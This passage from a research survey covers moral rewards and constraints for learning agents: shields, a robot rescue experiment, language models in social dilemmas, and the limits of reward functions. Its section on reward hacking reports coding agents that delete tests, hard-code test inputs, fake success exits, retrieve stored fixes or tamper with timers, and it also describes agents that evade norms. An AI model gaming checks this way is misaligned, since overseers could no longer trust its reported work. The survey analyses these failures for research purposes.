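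None of the car's duties is a duty to help, but Ross's list includes beneficence. A tolerance could allow an agent to miss some chances to help while still penalizing it for missing too many.

### Filters for agents that learn

Later papers extended the constrained approach. The same group added the idea of a moral community in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) combines lexicographic preferences with a logic of time to assess plans against both an agent's values and its desires. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) concerns constraints from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *MoralityGym* (2026) is a benchmark for the moral alignment of agents that make decisions in sequence.

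The 2021 method plans with a full model of the world, including the probability of every outcome. A reinforcement learner usually has no such model, so researchers often give it a *shield*, a filter that blocks actions likely to break a rule. Emery Neufeld and colleagues built a shield called a normative supervisor, which uses a theorem prover to work out which actions a set of rules forbids in the current situation.

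Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, shows a weakness of adding a shield after training. A robot had to deliver a package across a river with two bridges, and a person stood permanently on the shorter route, which the robot had learned to take. When the shield stopped it from pushing the person off, the robot kept trying to get onto the same bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 attempts. When it trained with the shield in place, it learned to use the other bridge and delivered every time.

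### A robot that has to rescue people

The main version of Dargasz's world has one narrow bridge. The robot can knock someone off it by walking into them, and people sometimes fall into the river from the shore. Nobody can get out of the water without the robot's help.

The robot has a duty not to push people and a duty to rescue them, but only the first works as a constraint, letting the robot continue its delivery as long as it avoids the forbidden step. Rescue is a *moral goal*, for which the robot abandons its delivery and follows a separate policy until nobody is left in the water. Dargasz considers treating rescue as a constraint with a limit of zero drownings, but thinks this may stretch the concept of a constraint too far. It could also leave the robot with no permitted action. If someone on the bridge is standing between the robot and a drowning person, moving forward risks pushing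 the person on the bridge, while waiting risks letting the other drown.

The robot starts with no moral rules and learns them from a *moral judge*. This design follows *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) and uses the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons. Each rule links a fact to a duty, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them".

1. Someone falls into the water. The robot has no rule about this, so it carries on with its delivery.
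2. The judge tells it which duty it neglected and why: it should have attempted a rescue, because someone was in the water.
3. The robot adds this rule. From now on, its rescue policy takes control when someone is in the water, unless another duty gets in the way.
4. Later, a person on the bridge blocks the way to someone drowning. The robot knows both rules but has no ranking for them, so it picks one at random. Suppose it chooses not to push.
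5. The judge again tells it to rescue. The robot now ranks rescue above not pushing.

These duties restrict the robot to very different degrees. If somebody is standing directly in front of it on the bridge, the ban on pushing removes one of its six actions, and it chooses the best of the other five for the delivery. The duty to rescue removes five of the six, because the robot must take the step its rescue policy selects. The duty to rescue therefore leaves the robot much less latitude than the ban does, even though philosophers often describe duties of beneficence as leaving latitude.

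That seems right for a drowning person. But Dargasz also tested a case where the person was stuck in the water and in no danger of drowning. The robot took the shortest route to the person, even though it could have delivered the package on the way by taking a slightly longer one. She thinks the detour would probably have been morally permissible, but the robot's design rules it out.

### The person on the bridge

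Dargasz compared this robot with one that learned from a single reward. She used Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method to calculate the ethical weight, which came to about 3.5. Both robots delivered the package in all 1,000 test episodes.

| Robot | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | People pushed off the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from the judge | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Single reward | 874 | 874 | 0 |

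Each robot rescued everyone who fell in, but only the robot with rules pushed anyone. The reward-trained robot had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where a person walking along the far shore would fall in and went there to wait, which explains why it made more rescues. The other robot often delivered its package before the person fell in, which ended the episode before the fall could be counted.

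Dargasz argues that the reward-trained robot had learned too much about one simulation. It relied on an exact drowning time that the judge didn't know and a real rescuer wouldn't either. The objection is fair, especially to waiting at the spot where the accident always happens. But the robot with rules knocked 44 people into a river to save a step, which is hard to defend as better moral reasoning.

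Those pushes result partly from how the duty to rescue is worded. Two duties conflict if no single next action satisfies both. The robot has to rescue people *as quickly as possible*, so even a one-step wait violates the duty to rescue. It therefore detects a conflict, ranks rescue first, and pushes. If its duty were to rescue people *before they drown*, it could wait a step and satisfy both duties.

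In a further test, Dargasz started every episode with this conflict and made the outcomes random. A collision had a 50% chance of knocking the person off the bridge, and a person in the water could drown at any step.

| Chance of drowning per step | Rescues in 1,000 episodes | People pushed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

The robot's priorities don't change with the odds. Dargasz counts this as an advantage, because a reward-trained agent might suddenly behave differently when the risk rises from 10% to 11%, a change with no moral significance. That is reasonable for small changes, but it also means the robot keeps pushing people when most of its rescues fail. If the bridge clears after one step, waiting would reduce the chance of rescue by 10% in the first row and 30% in the last. The robot would lose roughly 76 and 124 rescues respectively, and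 avoid about 450 pushes each time. (This estimate ignores the time the robot spends pulling out the people it has pushed.) Dargasz acknowledges that probabilities should sometimes affect the ranking, and suggests adding rules that reverse it when there is likely to be enough time to wait.

### A rule still needs a reward

The robot learns its duties from the judge, but it learns how to carry them out from ordinary rewards. According to the judge, it should go first to whoever fell in first, but it goes to the nearest person because its rescue policy earns a reward only when nobody is left in the water. Some of the difficulty of specifying rewards has therefore moved into the rescue policy. Read literally, the published formula also gives this reward when the last person drowns, because drowned people leave the map, but the failed rescues in the random tests suggest that the program handles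 this differently.

The ban on pushing also depends on learning, because the shield blocks the steps that a trained neural network predicts would knock someone off. When Dargasz moved the person from one bridge to the other without retraining the network, the robot pushed people 438 times in 1,000 episodes and never detected a conflict between its duties. The rules still prohibited pushing, but the network no longer correctly predicted which steps would cause it.

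Keeping the parts separate makes repairs easier. When people began falling in at a different spot, the robot rescued someone in only 99 of the 396 episodes that called for a rescue. Dargasz fixed this by retraining the rescue policy alone, whereas the reward-trained robot needed a new ethical weight and complete retraining. The robot with rules also worked on a larger map with three bridges, where it made 568 rescues in 577 episodes with someone in the water and pushed people 40 times. Calculating the ethical weight for that map exceeded a two-hour limit.

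### Whose norms?

The judge in these tests was a program that already contained the rules and their ranking. The results show that the robot can recover an existing list of priorities from corrections, which is much easier than learning from people who disagree. The published procedure only adds rankings, so if one judge ranks rescuing above not pushing and a later judge ranks them the other way, each rule ends up ranked above the other.

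The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) proposes π-NoCCHIO, a system for agents that have to follow the norms of several stakeholders. A set of advisors, in the role of Jiminy Cricket, reasons about whether a norm applies in the present situation. The learning agent, in the role of Pinocchio, learns to do its task while following their guidance. The design draws on an earlier system that considers arguments from parties such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement.

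Norms have exceptions, and those exceptions can have exceptions. For example, a delivery robot shouldn't enter a private garden unless someone there has collapsed, but the ban applies again if an ambulance crew is already treating them. Writing down these reasons by hand is slow, and designers may not think of them all. Alcaraz therefore developed an algorithm to extract the arguments behind the advisors' decisions automatically. This could help a designer find out when people think a duty to help applies, though it would also reproduce the advisors' mistakes.

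Alcaraz also warns about *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games its norms, similar to reward hacking. Duties to help seem especially vulnerable to this. If a robot must rescue anyone it sees in the water, it can avoid the duty by choosing a route with no view of the river. This doesn't break the rule, so a filter that checks only for violations would not catch it.

### Help that can always wait

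A ban on pushing is easy to monitor because each violation happens at a definite step. Computer scientists call such a requirement a *safety property*. Any sequence of events that violates a safety property does so within a finite number of steps, and no later event can undo the violation.

The duty to rescue people before they drown is also a safety property, because a drowning can't be undone. A robot that stands still never pushes anyone, but people near it can still drown. To rescue them, it needs a plan for reaching them in time, which a filter on individual steps can't supply.

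A duty to help eventually is a *liveness property*, meaning that any finite sequence of events can still continue in a way that satisfies it. In Dargasz's example, a robot ought at some point to pull out a person who is stuck in the water but won't drown. If the robot has ignored them for 1,000 steps, it can still pull them out at step 1,001, so no finite sequence of steps violates the duty, and a shield has no action to block.

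Many imperfect duties have this form. Grandi and colleagues use a temporal logic that can express "eventually", but an agent that discounts the future has a reason to keep putting the duty off. Suppose helping reduces the agent's reward by 1, and it discounts by 0.9 per step. The discounted loss is 1 if it helps now, about 0.35 if it waits ten steps, and about 0.005 if it waits fifty. No policy is best, because the agent can always wait one more step, lose less, and still satisfy the duty.

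The obvious fix is to require a minimum amount of help per episode, such as three donations, so that an agent that makes only two has clearly fallen short. The tolerance in Svegliato and colleagues' version of prima facie duties could express this requirement if each missing donation counts as a neglected duty. However, a small calculation shows that this fix has a drawback.

In a ten-step episode, an agent with the same discount factor loses 2.71 in discounted reward if it makes its three donations immediately and 1.30 if it makes them in the last three steps. It will therefore wait until the end, even if its neighbour is hungry at the start. An earlier deadline would reduce the delay but also remove some of the latitude that the minimum was meant to preserve.

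The agent also has to track how much it has given and how much time is left. In the Ethical Gathering Game, adding a donation count from zero to three and a clock of 400 steps would increase the number of states from 18,432 to about 29.5 million. The designer could drop the count by requiring three donations on average, but the agent could then give six apples in half its games and none in the other half.

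A fixed minimum also doesn't depend on need. If the minimum is three apples and a neighbour needs only one, the agent has to give away two more that help nobody, like the surplus that filled the donation box. If the neighbour needs five, the agent can stop at three. Murphy might accept stopping there if three were the agent's fair share, but Singer would not.

It seems better to reserve the minimum for help that isn't urgent and to set deadlines for emergencies according to need. Dargasz suggests a ranking for the bridge that would do this. The robot's first duty would be to rescue people before they drown, its second to avoid pushing anyone, and its third to rescue people as quickly as possible. It could wait for the bridge to clear when there was time, and would still help someone who was stuck but not drowning. But to follow this ranking, the robot would have to estimate how long a person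 can stay afloat, and in Dargasz's tests neither the robot nor its judge had access to the drowning timer.

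## Language models trained with moral rewards in social dilemmas

The foragers and robots described above started with no knowledge and learned to act in a single simulated world. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it about right and wrong, before it receives a moral reward. It also reads its situation as words, so a designer can put it in a new one by writing a new description. For these reasons, researchers hope that a model rewarded for helping in one game will also help in other situations.

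### From tables of values to text

The approach began with ordinary Q-learners. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi gave pairs of them moral rewards in repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent either cooperates or defects in every round, like giving or keeping the apple in the first section's example. Utilitarian agents earned the sum of both agents' payoffs. Deontological agents lost 5 for defecting against an agent that had cooperated in the previous round. "Kindness" agents earned 5 each time they cooperated.

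After 10,000 rounds, all three types cooperated with everyone, including a selfish agent that defected against them in all 100 runs. A fourth type received a higher reward when the two players' payoffs were closer together. This agent gets the same reward whether both players do equally badly or equally well, and when two of them played each other, both ended up defecting in half the runs, although longer training slowly led them to cooperate. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, a later paper by the same three researchers, studies mixed populations of moral learners.

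Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, then replaced the table of values with Gemma2-2b-it, a very small open model from Google. The prompt contains the payoffs and both players' moves in the last round, and the model must answer with one of two labels, action1 (cooperate) or action2 (defect). The prompt does not mention the prisoner's dilemma or cooperation. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, makes well-rewarded answers more likely while penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Any answer other than the two labels receives a penalty of 6.

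Each model trained for 1,000 episodes. Some played five rounds per episode against *tit-for-tat*, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. Others played three rounds against a second language model that was also learning.

### One round under each reward

The payoffs are those of the apple-giving game with 1 added to each. Both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 4.

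The utilitarian reward is $R_M + R_O$, where $R_M$ is the model's payoff and $R_O$ is its opponent's. The deontological reward is −3 if the model defects after its opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. A combined reward adds this penalty to the model's own payoff.

Suppose the opponent cooperated last time. The first number in each cell is the model's reward if the opponent cooperates again, and the second is its reward if the opponent defects.

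| Reward | Cooperate | Defect | Favours | If the opponent defected last time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3, 0 | 4, 1 | Defect | Defect |
| Deontological | 0, 0 | −3, −3 | Cooperate | No preference |
| Utilitarian | 6, 4 | 4, 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Own payoff plus deontological | 3, 0 | 1, −2 | Cooperate | Defect |

The utilitarian reward comes closest to beneficence, because it favours cooperation by 2 points, the other player's gain of 3 minus the model's loss of 1. If cooperating gave the other player only half a point, this reward would favour defecting. The utilitarian reward is twice the reward of an agent that counts its own and its partner's payoffs equally, so it has the same weaknesses.

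The deontological reward penalizes the model for defecting against a player who has just cooperated, but it never requires the model to help a player who hasn't helped first. This is closer to reciprocity than to beneficence, which includes helping strangers who have done nothing for us. When the model is also rewarded for its own payoff, the norm makes it play tit-for-tat, and any penalty above 1 would be enough.

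### What the training changed

Tennant and colleagues found that the model trained on its own payoff learned to defect nearly all the time. A patient player does better against tit-for-tat by cooperating, although they call constant defection an equilibrium. Constant cooperation earns 3 points a round, while constant defection earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, so cooperation earns more for any discount factor above one third. The rewards are defined one round at a time, so the training probably didn't reward an answer for its effect on later rounds. If so, the moral rewards only had to outweigh the one-point gain from defecting in a single round.

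They did overcome it. The deontological model avoided defecting against a cooperator nearly 100% of the time, and during training it also began to cooperate more in general, though it wasn't rewarded for this. The utilitarian model reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat. The model with the combined reward cooperated and defected about equally often but still avoided betraying cooperators. When two language models trained together, the utilitarian and combined versions defected slightly more.

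Every prompt included an instruction to choose the action that would earn the most points. In a single round that action is to defect, so the model learned from the moral rewards to disregard part of its instructions. A designer may not want an assistant to learn to do this in general.

Tennant and colleagues also tried to retrain selfish models. They rewarded each model for its own payoff for 500 episodes, then gave it a moral reward for another 500. Cooperation rose, but not to the level of models that had moral rewards throughout. They say the retrained models played much like the purely moral ones in later tests, but also report that every model with a mixed history fell further short of its moral goals than models trained on a single moral reward. In one test without payoffs, the model retrained with the deontological reward was still more likely than chance to answer defection with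 defection. The retrained models had only half as much moral training, so their remaining selfishness could come from the first 500 episodes or from too little moral training afterwards. Comparing them with a model given only 500 episodes of moral training would distinguish these explanations.

### Four more games

After training, the models played the prisoner's dilemma and four other games against an opponent that moved at random, with the actions relabeled action3 and action4. Tennant and colleagues measured *moral regret*, the gap between the highest moral reward a model could have earned and the moral reward it earned.

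The deontological model had very little regret in every game, but the utilitarian model did worse in the coordination games, where the players need to match each other's choices. To help explain this, the table gives the two players' combined payoff per round, with the average against a random opponent in the last two columns.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect | Always cooperate | Always defect |
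|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | **5** | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | **5.5** | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | **4.5** | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | **4** |

In four of the five games, a player that always cooperates does at least as well for the pair as one that always defects. Always cooperating does worse only in Defective Coordination, where the utilitarian model did especially badly because it cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs or its opponent's last move. It had learned to cooperate rather than to raise the pair's total payoff. Tennant and colleagues suggest the same explanation, since the model was trained only on a game where cooperating is best.

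The deontological model's low regret is also less impressive in Defective Coordination, where following the norm perfectly can leave both players worse off. If the opponent has just "cooperated", the norm requires the model to do the same, which earns each player at most 1. If both defected, they would get 4 each.

### Language models that share a lake

Other researchers have tested language models as their developers released them, without adding a moral reward. Many of these experiments use GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. Under the rules in *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units. Each round, every agent decides how much to take, and the remainder doubles, up to the limit. If fewer than 5 units remain, the lake collapses.

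If five agents each take 10 units from a lake of 100, the remaining 50 doubles back to 100. They can do this for all 12 rounds and end with 120 units each. If they each take 20, the lake is empty after one round.

In the original experiments, only a small fraction of models kept the resource alive. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which adds agents with unequal power, attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. A reward for caring about others wouldn't fix that by itself. Better reasoning may not be enough either, since *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs GovSim with somewhat newer models than the original 2024 ones, in teams of three or five agents that all use GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini,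 Qwen-3-32B or Llama-3.3-70B.

Leaving fish in the lake is mostly restraint, as in the Harvest game. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies a harder moral problem. Five agents fish, write laws as short computer programs, and vote on them. In the worst conditions, the lake can't feed all five through fishing alone. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted those laws down. They also sacrificed other agents and themselves while voicing ethical concern, and the experimenters could steer this disposition. Dying for the group goes well beyond any ordinary duty of beneficence, so it isn't obvious that a designer should want more of it.

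Rewarding agents for the group's total would not determine how that total is divided. *Kant-Q* (2026) trained simple Q-learners, rather than language models, on the total catch in GovSim's fishery. The fishery survived and agents caught 113 tons on average, but the catch was divided unevenly (a Gini ratio of 0.30). Agents that learned a single action for everyone to take caught 120 tons each.

### Asking for a gift

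Other experiments test giving instead of restraint. In a public goods game, agents contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models in a four-player version. Each point an agent contributes returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 in total.

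In experiments, people typically contribute about half of their points at first and much less by the end. Eight of the eleven models with enough data started close to the human level, but none finished close to it. Seven gave more at the end than at the start. Bin Tareaf also ran the dictator game, which is close to a pure test of giving because one player divides a sum and the other has no say. No model matched the human average of 28%.

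*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed models in public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas with an explicit moral context. The models often failed to act on that context, particularly when doing so reduced their own payoff. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason became free-riders, leaving others to contribute. In Bin Tareaf's tests, instructing Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points.

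Some researchers use a *donation game*, a one-sided version of the apple-giving game in which a donor can give to a recipient. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) examines whether a norm of donating can emerge over many generations of agents. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses self-interested agents that never meet the same partner twice, so a recipient can't repay a donor. Such an agent has a reason to donate only if others hear about the donation and treat the agent better later. Its gifts would do as much good as anyone's, but they would lack the motive in Cullity's definition of beneficence.

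### Training without a moral reward

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models become greedy when several are trained in the ordinary way, each to maximise its own reward in a social dilemma, even though nobody intends this. The paper instead uses Advantage Alignment, a method that takes account of the other agents' learning. Models trained this way cooperate with one another and punish greedy players, so they are harder to exploit than the utilitarian agents of 2023. However, they still pursue their own reward and help others because doing so increases it.

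A designer can also train a model on examples instead of a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computed the optimal choices under an economic model of a moral person and fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate those choices.

### Principles written in words

A formula such as $R_M + R_O$ can be inspected, but it needs a payoff for each player, and most moral situations don't have defined payoffs. The common alternative is to derive the reward from judgements about a model's answers. People can supply these judgements, or a language model can compare answers against written principles, as in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. The designer states the principles in ordinary language, and the judging model interprets them in each case.

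An and Du (2025) combined the two approaches in *MoralReason*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 written instructions for utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based reasoning, and had it choose between two actions in each of 680 dilemmas. Its choices became the answer key. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on one framework at a time. The reward was 3 for choosing the action in the key, −1 for the other action and −3 for an unclear answer. The model also received a bonus of 0.3 for each word it used from a list associated with the framework, with the bonus capped at 2.

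Keywords can't give the wrong choice a higher reward than the right one, because a wrong choice with every keyword bonus scores 1 and a right choice with none scores 3. However, the training algorithm compares four answers to the same dilemma. If all four make the same choice, their rewards differ only because of keywords, so the model learns to use moral vocabulary.

On 50 dilemmas the model had not trained on, its utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and its deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics did not improve the score. The scores rank the frameworks against one another, so 0.964 doesn't mean that the model chose the utilitarian action 96% of the time. An and Du selected the best score the model reached on these 50 dilemmas at any point in training, which biases the results upward. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

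When rewards are based on payoffs, a researcher can calculate exactly how far a model fell short and whether the other player ended up better off. Rewards based on an answer key let a researcher measure how often a model agrees with a judge about situations that have no payoffs, and how often moral theories disagree (in 171 of the 680 dilemmas). But agreement with the judge doesn't directly measure welfare, because nobody in a written dilemma receives anything.

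The judge's reading of a principle is also open to dispute. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will, and Claude's utilitarian answer was to kill him. A utilitarian could well object that armies that kill the wounded cause more suffering in the long run. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, propose combining pre-defined moral rewards with learned ones.

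### A disposition, or a familiar game?

A model that behaves well in a matrix game may only have recognised the game. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, usually with a moral attached. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) describes a test for such recognition using another well-known game, in which players earn points for choosing the same option. Fourteen models were given the rules and asked what they were reminded of and how the game would end, and they identified both the type of game and the likely outcome.

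Tennant and colleagues hid the name of their game, and they tested the trained models with several changes to the prompt.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| New labels, same order | Similar choices |
| Payoffs in sentences instead of a table | Similar choices |
| Meanings of the two training labels swapped | The selfish model looked moral and the moral models looked worse |
| Rows and columns of the table both reversed | The selfish model looked more cooperative than the moral ones |
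| A story about cleaning a shared flat, without payoffs | Choices closer to random, but still leaning the way the model was trained |

These results suggest that recognising the textbook game doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour, since a model that simply recalled the prisoner's dilemma should have handled swapped labels. But they support a different shortcut, in which the model learns to prefer a label or a position in the table. The flat-cleaning story is the best evidence for a broader disposition, but cleaning was action3 and waiting was action4, so a model that had learned to pick the lower number would also have tended to choose cleaning. Repeating the story with the labels swapped would help to show which of the two the model had learned.

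An and Du's unseen dilemmas differ more from the training game than Tennant and colleagues' test games, which An and Du argue were too similar to the original to prove much. An and Du's own test may allow a shortcut too. Claude's deontological answer was the first action in 74.7% of cases, and its utilitarian answer in 58.5%. If these shares hold across all 680 dilemmas, the utilitarian answer is the second action in at least 110 of the 171 where the theories disagree, so a model could do fairly well by learning to pick the second option.

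The evidence from models without moral training is mixed as well. Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama-3.1's by 40. But changes in presentation shifted behaviour significantly in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes in content, such as a self-interested persona, did so in 56 of 111. A model can reasonably respond to content, but a persona removed all of Gemma-2's cooperation, which suggests that its tendency to cooperate was weak.

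A model's behaviour in one game is also a poor guide to another.

| Model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution to the public good, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% → 0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 100% | 50% → 99% |

Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the game with a partner but gave everything in the group game, and Qwen3-32B did nearly the reverse. A model with a general disposition to help should have helped in both games.

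A better test is to vary how much good a gift does and see whether the model's giving changes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a suitable game, in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group raises less than 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability $p$. If each player gives 20 over the game, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each keeps $40(1-p)$ on average, which is 4 at $p = 0.9$ and 36 at $p = 0.1$. An agent that acts for the good of others should therefore give when $p = 0.9$ and stop when $p = 0.1$, while one that has merely learned to cooperate will give in both cases.

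## What a reward function can miss in a moral value

An agent that keeps contributing after its contributions have stopped helping anyone has learned to contribute, which isn't quite the same as learning to help. A reward can also miss a moral value because some goals can't be written as a single reward and because an average can hide individual disasters. People disagree about what the value requires, and some philosophers doubt that maximising a number is a way of acting morally.

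### Agents optimise what is measured

The argument about proxies is that a learning agent maximises the reward as written, which is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. If some behaviour raises the reward without serving the designer's purpose, training strengthens it just as it would strengthen the intended behaviour, and the result is reward hacking.

AI agents that write software provide some of the clearest recent examples. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers usually build training tasks for these agents. They copy a public software project, reset it to a date before someone fixed a bug, and give the agent a description of the bug. The agent earns its reward if hidden tests pass, so passing the tests stands in for a correct fix. Known hacks include deleting the tests, writing code that works only on the test inputs, and making the program exit early with a success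 signal. *Coding or Cheating?* investigates agents that look for the original fix inside the environment instead of working it out. The fix may be there because resetting a project can leave later changes in its stored history.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises similar reports from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In these reports, advanced models exploited visible tests, reused stored answers, or manipulated the timer that measured them.

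Reinforcement learning may make reward hacking more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave the same tasks to two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and only R1-Zero had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, V3 exploited the tasks at a rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero at 13.9%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls this strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more reward hacking, while *EvalSafetyGap* calls it suggestive. "Suggestive" seems right, because this is one pair of models and their training also differed in other ways.

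The Ethical Gathering Game has the same weakness. Agents can earn reward for donating apples that go unused and, if the bonus is too large, for repeatedly donating apples and taking them back. Reward hacking may be harder to notice in the game than in software. Anyone who looks at the code can see that a test is missing, but a useless donation looks the same as a useful one unless somebody checks whether the recipient was hungry.

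Designers can close each loophole they find. This works well in a small game, where a designer can work through the possible cycles by hand. It works less well for an agent with access to a whole computer, because designers can close only the loopholes they know about. A more general safeguard is to judge agents by outcomes that aren't part of the reward, such as survival or how much the worst-off agent holds. But if designers use those outcomes to choose between rewards, the outcomes gradually become targets too.

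### Goals that no single reward can express

Even a designer who knows exactly how an agent should behave may be unable to write a reward for that behavior. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and, in some cases, the next state. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies and asked whether some reward makes every policy in the set better than every policy outside it. They proved that no such reward exists for some tasks, such as always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

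Another of their examples is easy to adapt to helping. Suppose an agent meets one neighbour every morning and another every evening, and its choices don't affect whom it meets. It should help exactly once a day but may choose when. Whatever rewards the designer picks, the returns satisfy

$$V(\text{morning only}) + V(\text{evening only}) = V(\text{both}) + V(\text{neither}).$$

Each side contains the same four returns, from helping and not helping in the morning and from helping and not helping in the evening. If both policies on the left were better than both on the right, the left side would be larger, but the two sides are equal. So no reward of this kind can express even this simple imperfect duty. For the same reason, no such reward can express a basic form of impartiality, in which the agent must help both neighbours or neither.

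Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some tasks that no reward could express. Tasks were harder to express when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also showed that a task can be expressible in each of two worlds even though no single reward works in both, so a designer may need to know in advance which world the agent will be in.

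The usual reply is to add information to the state. Suppose the discount factor is $\gamma$ and the agent can see in the evening whether it helped that morning. The designer can give a reward of 1 for helping in the morning, $1/\gamma$ for helping in the evening after not helping earlier, and a penalty for helping twice. Both acceptable policies then have the same return, and the other two have lower returns. This works, but each extra fact gives the agent more states to learn about.

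Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied agents with several rewards and a rule for ranking policies by their returns. They proved that a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. This excludes lexicographic orderings, maximin over several returns, and constraints, except in trivial cases.

A single reward function also can't express most goals about what is *possible*, such as "always be able to return to the start", in every world. In one known world, a reward can express this goal by listing the states from which return is possible, but those states differ between worlds. Rewarding a helper for the number of places someone can reach has the same problem, because that number depends on the map.

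Skalse and Abate's result and the embedding theorem are both correct, although they seem to contradict each other. The theorem shows that a large enough ethical weight makes an agent behave as if ethics came first, which only requires the best policy to be the right one. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank *every* pair of policies correctly, including policies that choose at random.

The garbage example from the first section shows the difference. The last two policies in the table throw the garbage slightly more than half the time and use the bin otherwise.

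| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Total at $w = 3$ | Total at $w = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the bin | 5 | 1 | **8** | **105** |
| Push aside | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Throw 50.5% of the time | 7.525 | −0.01 | 7.495 | 6.525 |
| Throw 50.05% of the time | 7.5025 | −0.001 | 7.4995 | 7.4025 |

When policies are ranked by ethical return first, pushing the garbage aside ranks above both random policies because its ethical return is higher. At a weight of 3, it ranks below both. A weight of 100 corrects only one of these rankings, and for any weight, some random policy close enough to 50% ranks above pushing. Using the bin ranks first at every weight above 2.5.

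Skalse and Abate insist on the full ranking because learners in complex worlds rarely find the best policy. This is a fair objection to relying on the theorem in large games. At a weight of 3, throwing the garbage and pushing it aside both total 7, so an agent that never discovered the bin would have no reason to prefer pushing. The objection is much weaker in small worlds, because a table of values can converge to the best policy there.

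These limits apply to single rewards, not to all reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for lexicographic orderings and constraints. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. For the two neighbours, a designer could use one reward to set a minimum amount of help and another to set a maximum.

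### Good on average, terrible on Tuesday

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises an expected return, so an agent can make up for a bad episode with a good one. Suppose a neighbour needs three donated apples to survive each game, and extra apples are useless. The designer can cap the credit for donations at three apples, either on the average over many games or within each game.

| Policy | Average given | Cap applied to the average | Cap applied in each game | Games survived |
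|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give 3 every game | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Give 6 in half the games, 0 in the rest | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |

If the cap applies to the average, the two policies look equally good, although the neighbour starves half the time under the second.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested this distinction in Craftax, a survival game in which agents gather resources and fight or avoid creatures. In their main task, an agent could score more by killing harmless animals, and each killing counted as a violation. They compared four training methods: fixed penalties, weighted sums, a constraint on the average number of violations, and a score calculated for each episode as a whole. Their formula for the last of these is

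$$u = \sigma\big(12(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - c\,v,$$

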